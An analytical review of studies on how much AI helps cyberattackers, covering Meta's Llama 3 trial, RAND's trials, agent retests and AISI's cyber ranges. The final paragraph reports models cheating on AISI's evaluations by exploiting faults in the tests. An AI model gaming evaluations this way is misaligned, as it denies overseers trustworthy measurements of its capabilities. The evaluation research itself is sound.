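# Skeptical Evidence on AI Uplift for Cyberattackers

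## What uplift means and the first expert assessments

In research on AI and cybersecurity, *uplift* is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker achieves without it, using other available tools. Governments and AI companies want to know its size because it affects whether a model is safe to release and which defences to fund first. Several research teams have found little or no uplift, including Meta in a 2024 trial with its Llama 3 model, RAND in a 157-person trial for the UK AI Security Institute, and a Cambridge-led team in a study of underground forums. Other evidence, much of it newer and about AI that acts by itself, suggests that AI does help attackers. The disagreement is largely because the teams measured different things.

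### Uplift and capability

Uplift is the difference AI makes compared with a baseline, which is whatever the comparison group may use, typically search engines and ordinary hacking software but no AI. If a model gives flawless instructions for a task but the first result of a web search gives the same instructions, the model is capable, yet its uplift on that task is close to zero. Conversely, a model that cannot finish an attack alone may still save a person many hours. A test of capability, meaning what a model can do by itself, is therefore not enough to determine its uplift.

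Most capability tests in this field are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player hacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Real attacks are longer, and security researchers describe them as an attack chain, the sequence of steps from first look at a target to control of it. An attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), gets in, often by sending an employee a deceptive message (phishing), moves on to more valuable machines (lateral movement), and then copies data out (exfiltration) or encrypts it for ransom. Someone with a chatbot, a model that answers questions, still has to carry out each step personally. An agent is a model that runs commands, reads the results and continues by itself.

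The direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of people AI, give another group only the baseline tools, and compare their results. The results will always differ a little by luck. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose AI raises the share of people who finish a task from 20% to 30%. By a standard calculation, a study with 30 people in each group has only about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take roughly 290 people in each group.

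### What a success rate leaves out

Even a large trial can miss uplift if the researchers measure the wrong thing. A simple model makes this concrete:

expected harm = attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that in one year 1,000 attackers make 10 attempts each, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £50,000. The expected harm is £5 million. If AI saves each attacker enough time to make 20 attempts, the expected harm doubles to £10 million. A researcher who measured only success rates would record no uplift, because the rate is still 1%.

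The average success rate can fall even as total harm rises. If AI draws in another 1,000 attackers who succeed half as often as the originals, again with 10 attempts each, they add £2.5 million of harm but lower the average success rate from 1% to 0.75%. Small increases also compound. Raising all four factors by a fifth slightly more than doubles the harm, but the success rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, a change that almost no trial could detect.

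Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine attack scenarios on these same four factors. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, distinguished efficacy uplift (a better chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (reaching larger, more valuable or better-defended victims). For each scenario, they used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate harm with little or no AI use, then estimated how each factor would shift given a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, they found more expected harm with the AI of the time than without it. No single factor drove the increase, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

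These figures are structured opinion. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and the team used language models in the role of experts to produce estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts also varied much more in their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than of probabilities. This is inconvenient because a trial of success rates doesn't measure those quantities.

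Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main risk is AI reducing the time, money or rare skill that some steps of an attack have historically required. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, can take an expert months, which has kept many people out. Speeding up a step that was already easy changes little. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical attack chains, and looked for the steps that hold attackers back.

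Rodriguez and colleagues then ran an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on 50 challenges aimed at such bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded from this that the AI of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale. The model is long out of date, but the argument about bottlenecks does not depend on it. That argument also gives a reason to distrust any average over many tasks, because a large saving on one bottleneck can matter more than small savings everywhere else.

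### Assessments from January 2024 to January 2025

Before anyone had run a sizeable trial, policymakers relied on expert judgement. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. Its analysts graded the uplift they expected over the following two years by type of attacker and step of the attack. On their scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

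| Step | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to them, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
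| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC did expect uplift. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks and heighten their impact. But it was skeptical about novelty, expecting better versions of existing techniques, with advanced uses confined to groups that had expertise, money and good training data. In the NCSC's press release, Lindy Cameron, then the centre's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". In the same release, James Babbage of the National Crime Agency said that AI would increase the number of cyber criminals, the first factor in the harm formula.

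The analysts used classified intelligence alongside industry, academic and open sources, and outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind each cell of the table. They assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the period, and said this assumption needed regular review. In a follow-up assessment to 2027, the NCSC considered it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of attackers the means to break into systems.

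On 14 February, three weeks after the first NCSC assessment, OpenAI and Microsoft published evidence from actual users. OpenAI had closed the accounts of five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), these groups wanted translation, background research, help with coding errors and simple scripts, and text probably meant for phishing. Microsoft compared one Chinese group's queries to ordinary search engine use. It described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers and reported no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, but thought language help would appeal to groups that rely on deceiving people.

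OpenAI made the more exact claim that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what public tools without AI could already do. This is a claim about uplift because it compares the model with a baseline. But the evidence for it came from earlier tests with outside security experts, and OpenAI said only that the five groups' behaviour was consistent with those tests. Account records alone could not have established the claim, because they show what the groups asked but not how the same groups would have done without a chatbot.

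One day later the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, released *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), which reviewed the literature for each phase of an attack and added a small comparison of this kind, a week-long experiment from June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, played online hacking games. On each level they used either web search or ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5.

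The participants found ChatGPT much faster when they needed a specific command. It helped less on open-ended problems, and they could not tell when it was wrong. In one case it said it had reversed a string of text but got only 25 of the 30 characters right. The error was easy to miss because the beginning and end were correct. One participant spent more than an hour on the wrong approach after a similar error. The model's guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, also blocked many of the broad questions that beginners most need to ask, but they did not do so reliably.

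Four people are far too few for a statistical comparison, so the experiment is best read as a description of how novices get stuck. In their reading of the literature, Hamin and Scott largely agreed with the NCSC. They expected AI to help with deception and with gathering public information, especially for attackers short of time and money, but saw little sign that it beat existing tools at finding software flaws. Even on phishing, the evidence was mixed. In two studies, emails written by a language model drew fewer clicks than those written by people with relevant expertise. Hamin and Scott also warned that their findings would change if AI wrote more accurate code or could act with real autonomy.

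The broadest of these reviews, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), examined the prompts that known government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries had typed into Gemini. Iranian groups were the heaviest users, and the Chinese groups' requests looked like those of an IT administrator trying to save time. Google's threat intelligence analysts saw productivity gains but no novel capabilities.

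Google also wrote that AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume", and that less-skilled attackers could use it to learn and to build tools more quickly. In the harm formula, this is uplift in the number of attempts, although people often quote the previous finding as evidence against uplift. Google could see only groups it had already identified, using its own service with guardrails in place, so a group that ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines would not appear in the review. Google expected agents to change the situation, and by November 2025 it was reporting new AI-enabled malware in active operations.

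### The dispute over GPT-4 and known vulnerabilities

These assessments all dealt mainly with people using chatbots. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent instead, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it, and a one-day vulnerability is one that is publicly known but still unrepaired on some systems. The researchers reproduced 15 one-day vulnerabilities in an isolated environment and gave GPT-4 a terminal, a browser, web search and the public description of each flaw.

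GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five tries, and succeeded in 40% of individual runs. Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none. GPT-4's successes included nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, which it could not simply have memorised. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 (7%).

The security researcher Chris Rohlf replied ten days later in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He had found published, working exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most of them a few lines long and linked from the official US database entry. An agent with web search could have looked them up, so the cut-off date of its training data proved little. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, without search, and it failed because it lacked a detail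 that the published exploits contained. In his reading, GPT-4 was combining existing material, which he accepted as useful automation but not as evidence that it could write exploits.

Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompt on ethical grounds, and Rohlf complained that nobody could check their results without the code or the model's outputs. The description both explains the flaw to the model and provides the best search term for finding a published exploit, so the drop from 87% to 7% without it would be expected whether the model worked out the exploits itself or found them online. Keeping the descriptions and switching off web search for all 15 flaws would have shown which explanation was right.

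Later models have made the argument about capability out of date. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes agents that developed exploits for a flaw with no public exploit to copy. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had autonomously built eight working exploits across 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser.

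Uplift is a separate question, and Fang and colleagues addressed it only with a rough cost estimate. A run cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit at a 40% success rate. They assumed a human expert would take half an hour at $50 an hour, or $25 per exploit, and concluded that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper. But they did not time any experts on these 15 flaws. If Rohlf is right that a usable exploit could often be found with a quick search, an expert might need far less than half an hour, and most of the saving could disappear.

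## Meta's 2024 trial and the limits of such trials

In July 2024 Meta published a timed comparison of people hacking with and without AI, a measurement Fang and colleagues had lacked. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) report it in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, alongside several other tests of Llama 3 405B, the largest of the models Meta was about to release. They found no statistically significant uplift.

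### Two hours of hacking

The participants were 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to test them. The other half, the novices, had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Of 141 volunteers, 97 qualified, 85 got a slot and 62 finished.

Each person spent an hour trying to take control of a practice machine on Hack The Box, a site for hacking exercises, using search engines but no AI. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent a second hour on a different machine of similar difficulty with Llama 3. They kept their internet access, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the model, so the trial measured what the model added to web search. The researchers randomised which machine came first.

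The model ran as an unmoderated chatbot, so refusals are unlikely to explain a weak result. Participants could paste text between the chatbot and their terminal. Nobody told them which model it was or how much to use it.

Wan and colleagues divided each challenge into four phases: scanning the target, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports against the terminal records.

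| With the model, compared with the hour without it | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference in completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said they learned faster with the model | 22 | 17 |
| Said the model reduced mental effort | 22 | 13 |

The novices' p-value of 0.34 means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. No novice finished a whole challenge in either hour. The time savings cover only people who completed the same phase in both hours, so they leave out anyone the model helped to complete a phase they had failed to complete before.

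The only statistically significant survey result was the novices' drop in mental effort. Participants who felt helped were barely faster than the rest (all correlations were below 0.2), which is a reason to distrust surveys as a measure of uplift. One expert was pleased to learn that the AI did as badly on these machines as they did.

### From "not significant" to "negligible"

In the body of the paper, Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" for both groups. They are more careful in their summary of limitations, where they say that the trial could detect only large effects, and in the appendix, where they write that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or some bias produced the differences.

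The appendix is right. A non-significant result means that zero uplift is compatible with the data. Calling uplift negligible also requires showing that large uplift is incompatible with the data, which this trial can't do. Treating the 39 and 32 phases as independent events gives a rough 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from about a quarter fewer phases with the model to nearly twice as many. Phases completed by the same person are not independent, so the exact ends of the range mean little, but a true gain of 50% would fit these results comfortably.

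The sample size explains most of this. With 30 people in each of two groups, a trial has roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations) at the usual 5% threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, puts the chance below 20%, which fits the stricter threshold it recommends. Testing each person twice can raise the chance by removing some of the noise from differences in skill, but only if the analysis compares each person's two results. Wan and colleagues used a log-rank test, which doesn't do this in its standard form. They wanted a larger sample but ran short of supervisors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts.

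### Which way the design pushes the result

More participants would have narrowed the interval but not removed the biases. The most obvious bias is that everyone used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice on a similar machine, which favours the model. If practice explains part of the novices' 22% gain, the true uplift is smaller. Giving half the participants the model first would have made it possible to separate the effect of practice from that of the model.

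Other features of the trial worked against the model. Participants used it in the last hour of a session booked for two and a half hours, and some early sessions overran, so people with other meetings may have rushed. One participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because the observers might want the full text. A sample answer in the paper took 37 seconds to generate, and a few dozen like it would take up a good part of the hour.

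The time limit also hides uplift. Someone who would have needed 70 minutes with the model and three hours without it gets the same score either way. There was also a floor effect for novices, because the tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed, which left little room for a difference to appear. In each hour, the 31 novices completed an average of about one of the four phases, even though Hack The Box users mostly rate both machines in the three easiest of its ten difficulty levels. No novice reached full control with or without the model, so the last phase could not show any uplift. The novices' curves separated visibly at the second phase, finding the weakness, but the difference was not significant. If that step is what holds beginners back, an average over all four phases understates a gain there.

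Using staff volunteers could have biased the result in either direction. Meta's technical employees are probably better than typical beginners at searching the web, which leaves less for a chatbot to add, but also better at noticing when the chatbot is wrong. Other problems only added noise, such as the self-reported times and an outage that forced seven of the experts to do their second hour on another day.

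Practice is probably the largest bias in the model's favour, and the floor effect is probably the largest against it. The published data do not show which bias was larger.

Meta also had an interest in the result, since a finding of large uplift would have been awkward just before a launch, especially of a model that anyone could download and Meta could not recall. There is no sign that the team hid anything, and the long list of weaknesses in the appendix suggests the opposite. The more realistic worry is that this interest affected smaller choices, such as how many people to recruit or whether to write "negligible" or "inconclusive" in the main text. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that developers often test models under intense commercial time pressure and leave basic methods out of their reports. Their reporting standard covers chemical and biological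 benchmarks, not human trials, but its requirement that developers state which results would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability would suit human trials too. If Meta had set a threshold in advance, readers would know whether a 22% gain should reassure them.

### The model acting alone

Wan and colleagues also tested models as agents. They made 85 runs with four models, 23 of them with Llama 3 405B. In each run, the model had 100 rounds of commands to attack one machine from another. The models were good at mapping the network. Some medium-risk steps succeeded, such as moving data between machines, but every attempt to run an exploit failed. Other language models graded the runs, and the team found that such graders sometimes recorded successes that had not happened.

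This test measured capability, had no human comparison group, and used a weak set-up. Wan and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, give them specialised agent software, or prompt them to plan or reason in steps. They acknowledge that a skilled attacker who did these things might get further. They also cite Naptime, a Google project in which agent software raised models' scores on the previous version of Wan and colleagues' benchmark by up to 20 times. The failed exploits therefore give only a lower bound on what the models of mid-2024 could do.

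### Problems that more participants would not solve

Many of the difficulties in Meta's trial are common to human uplift trials in general. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation RAND, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The trials covered biology, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the study provides little evidence about how developers run these trials in-house.

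One complaint was that the model can change during the study. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the change reaches all participants at the same time, the groups can still be compared, but the result no longer describes a single version of the model. If some people take part before the change and others after it, the results average over two different versions. The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed version until the study ends, which makes outside researchers dependent on the companies they are checking. Meta hardly faced this problem because it tested its own model in short sessions.

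The baseline also changes over time. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so a group limited to web search may be using AI without trying to. Trials also give their comparison groups different resources, from basic search to help from human experts, which makes their results hard to compare. Paskov and colleagues report proposals to standardize baselines and to name exactly which tools the AI displaces.

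A company deciding whether to release a model may want to know what it adds to the models already available, while a government planning its defences may care more about the total change since before AI. One interviewee called the danger of comparing each model only with those already available a "boiling frog" problem. If five successive models each raise attackers' success by 15% over the last, attackers' success doubles overall, yet a trial of any one model would probably find no significant effect.

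Users also differ in their skill with AI, and they improve with practice. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand and balance the groups on it, or train everyone first. Another interviewee thought people often confuse how well users can use a model now with how well they will use it over the next few years. For a model that stays available indefinitely, users' later skill matters more for safety. A one-hour session with an unfamiliar chatbot, as in Meta's trial, measures only their current skill.

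Comparison groups sometimes use AI anyway, since anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. In the earlier example, where AI raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, suppose a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate rises to 22.5%, the measured uplift shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, and the trial needs about 540 people per group instead of 290 for the same statistical power. Interviewees suggested locking down laptops, monitoring participants, and letting them admit to cheating at the end without penalty. Paying for good performance makes participants behave more like motivated attackers, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

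The hardest objection to answer is that the tasks may be unrealistic. "If it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" asked the interviewee from the cybersecurity trial. Real targets have defenders and alarms, and an attacker can choose among many routes, whereas a trial has to fix one or two. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Paskov and colleagues describe proposals to build shared libraries of tasks, with specialists judging in advance how well each task represents a real attack, and to score each step of a task separately, as Meta did. These changes would make trials easier to compare, but the participants would still be volunteers, who do not share real criminals' motives and patience.

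*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns many of these suggestions into instructions. Researchers should register their main outcome and analysis before collecting data, run a pilot to catch floor effects, log who actually used AI, and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing. For small effects, the guidelines suggest an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be too small to matter and claim "no meaningful uplift" only if the data exclude anything larger. Meta's novice results would fail this test at any sensible limit.

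The guidelines have not yet been tested in practice, and one of them is poorly suited to safety work. They recommend treating a new effect as established only at p < 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual threshold, to prevent false alarms in a young field. For someone deciding whether to release a model, however, missing a real uplift may be the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely unless the trial is larger. To keep the same chance of detecting the same rise from 20% to 30%, a trial would need about 490 people in each group instead of 290.

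## RAND's 2025–26 trial and its repeat with AI agents

RAND's trial had two and a half times as many participants as Meta's and gave them eight hours instead of one hour per machine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, commissioned it to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports little statistically significant uplift. Within months, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to an AI agent, which solved them all.

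### The trial with chatbots

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Aguirre and colleagues randomly gave half of them access to AI. Some participants were novices, and others were technical people, including some with a background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, not as agents.

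The main outcome was whether people finished any of three complete attack chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. None of these differences in completion or speed was significant.

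Like Meta's time savings, the speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, they were probably slower than average, and the true speedup for everyone else would be larger than 2.2 times. But few people finished, so the figure could also be mostly luck.

### How much uplift the trial could have missed

An 18-point gain is large, and a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. Suppose that 20% of novices finish the easiest chain without AI and 38% finish with it. The 20% is an assumption, chosen to make the calculation possible. The number of people needed in each group for 80% power at the 5% level is then

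n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.18² ≈ 96

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket is the random variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference to detect. Assuming a starting rate of 5% would lower the required sample to about 55 people per group, and assuming 40% would raise it to about 117.

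The trial had about 78 people in each arm, but the 18-point increase was among novices alone. If novices made up half of each arm, there were about 39 per arm, and the chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 38% was only about 43%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from roughly −2 to +38 points, which includes both no uplift and a near tripling of the novices' success rate.

The technical participants' 5-point gain is even harder to judge, because confirming a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 people per group. The 13-point gap between the two kinds of participant, which Aguirre and colleagues cautiously compare to the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, is also well within its margin of error, which is about 27 points either way under the same assumptions.

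The statistically insignificant results on the harder chains still limit how large the absolute uplift could be. If none of 78 people with AI finish a chain, the true success rate for people like them is very probably below 4%. Relative uplift is hard to measure when almost everyone fails, because distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 2% one would take thousands of participants. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the chatbots of August 2025 did not let ordinary users complete a difficult attack in a day. It is much weaker evidence about easy attacks, where most novices would presumably start.

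### Onboarding and refusals

For novices, the uplift was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and interpret it as AI giving people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going. They distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which improves performance at every step. A beginner who doesn't know what a tool is for may give up within the first hour, and a chatbot can prevent that without being much use later.

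If this is right, the trial's main outcome doesn't capture part of the risk. In the harm formula, onboarding affects the number of attackers and how long each one persists more than the chance that an attempt succeeds. RAND accordingly recommends that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that security teams prepare for more persistent ones.

The same pattern could also arise because later questions are harder and fewer people reach them, which leaves less room for a difference to show. The people who reach them with AI's help may also be weaker than those who get there alone, which would make AI look less useful at that stage even if it helped each person equally. Telling these explanations apart would require starting some novices partway through a chain, with and without AI.

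Refusals also held the AI group back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, or a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from chatbots with guardrails, whereas Meta's trial used an unmoderated model. This is the right measure for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot with guardrails, but it understates the uplift for someone using a model that doesn't refuse.

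It is unclear how much the trial understates the uplift. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who get further into an attack have more reason to ask questions that a model refuses. A third group using the same models without guardrails would have provided an unbiased estimate.

### Counting steps and counting finished attacks

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same data depending on whether they count completed steps or finished attacks. In a hypothetical four-step attack, AI helps only with the first step, a pure case of onboarding, and raises the share of people who complete it from 40% to 80%. Half of the people who reach each later step complete it, with or without AI.

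In this example, AI doubles both the average number of completed steps, from 0.75 to 1.5, and the share of people who finish, from 5% to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 people per group to detect the difference in how many finish, but about 20 to detect the difference at the first step.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, takes its name from slang for unskilled attackers who depend on other people's tools. In the experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, using either code written by mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The difference is statistically significant, unlike RAND's main estimates, although the study had a quarter as many participants as RAND's.

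Part of the reason is that scoring individual steps gives more information than a pass or fail. Che and colleagues also chose tasks that novices could plausibly manage and had experts check that each step was feasible, so they largely avoided the floor effect in RAND's trial. However, this makes the tasks less like a complete, difficult attack.

The result is still fragile. At the low end of the interval, the gain is about a sixth of a step, which hardly matters. The group with the code did better on seven of the eight tasks, but the effect was no longer significant when Che and colleagues treated each task as a separate experiment and combined the eight. That analysis gave a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a random person with the code would beat a random person without it, where 50% means no difference. They attribute the lack of significance to the small number of tasks, which is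 plausible.

Whether 0.88 steps is worrying depends on which steps they are. If the hard part of an attack comes at the end, as in Rodriguez and colleagues' argument about bottlenecks, getting further through the easy part does no damage by itself. But someone who gets further today may finish after another week of trying, and neither trial lasted long enough to test that. I expect the most useful trials would report both measures and weight the steps by how often they stop real attackers.

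### The same challenges with an agent

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports a retest of the challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung.

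This is a measurement of capability, with no comparison group and no novice participants. The researchers operating the models already knew the challenges, whereas a beginner might not notice that a process had hung or might struggle to install the software. In at least one case, a model also saved time and money by building on another model's progress on the same target.

Unlike most capability tests, this one had a baseline, because RAND had already given the same challenges to people without AI, and almost all of them failed the harder ones. When the baseline is close to zero, nearly every success with an agent is uplift. If novices with Claude Code finished a hard chain even half the time, the uplift would be close to 50 percentage points, and a trial with about 15 people per group would probably detect it. Sperisen and colleagues did not run that trial, but their conclusion that anyone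 who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks seems more likely than not to be correct.

The earlier finding still holds for the chatbots that participants used. But it is a poor guide to what a novice can do now, and it was already out of date when RAND published it in May 2026, because Opus 4.6 had come out in February.

Between RAND's studies, the models improved and an AI agent took the place of a person using a chatbot. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the switch to agents. The researchers followed 41 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. Poor prompts and missing context from the players often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. The best agent would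 have placed second, at a cost of $96.32.

That agent was the best of 12 combinations of software and model, which inflates the result, and the human teams did not all use the same models as the agents. Still, the contest suggests that a chatbot trial partly measures how well people prompt the chatbot. An agent writes its own next instruction, so a novice's poor prompting matters less.

A larger contest is harder to interpret because teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more skilled or committed to begin with. In November 2025 Hack The Box, the company whose practice machines Meta had used, invited human-only teams and teams with AI agents to attempt 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of the 120 active AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the 958 human-only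 teams. At a later Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 teams had agents, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

Accounts of the November contest also differ on who gained most. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams, while Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* says elite teams gained most, stressing their output and speed. Both can be true, because a team that would have solved most challenges anyway can save a lot of time but solve few extra ones.

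### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

AISI has tested agents on longer attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models on two ranges, one simulating a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

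Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved results by up to 59%, and required no extra skill from the operator. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack.

| Range | What the model faces | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network | Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps; later, Claude Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
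| Cooling Tower | Seven-step attack on an industrial control system | No model passed step 3 by February 2026; later, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt; GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges were easy targets in important ways. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the networks were small and undefended, and that the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Setting off alerts also carried no penalty. The human comparison was an estimate, and a later AISI account put the 32-step attack at roughly 20 expert hours instead of 14.

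AISI's cyber range Zero Energy addresses some of these objections. AISI spent five months building it, had experts review its defences, and left no deliberate weak route in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

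AISI listed many limitations. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions will do. Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no security team was watching, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details.

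However, the models might have done better with more computing, better agent software or a human partner. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Thesis9 also corrects a popular comparison between the model's fastest run, just over five hours, and AISI's five months of work. AISI spent those months building the network, and nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to break into it. Without that figure, nobody can estimate uplift from Zero Energy, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

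Models can also cheat on these tests. In July 2026, before the Zero Energy results, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a fault in the test scores a success without showing the skill the test is meant to measure. But some shortcuts, such as using a mistake in a network's configuration, would also work in a real attack. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of each run to decide which successes count.

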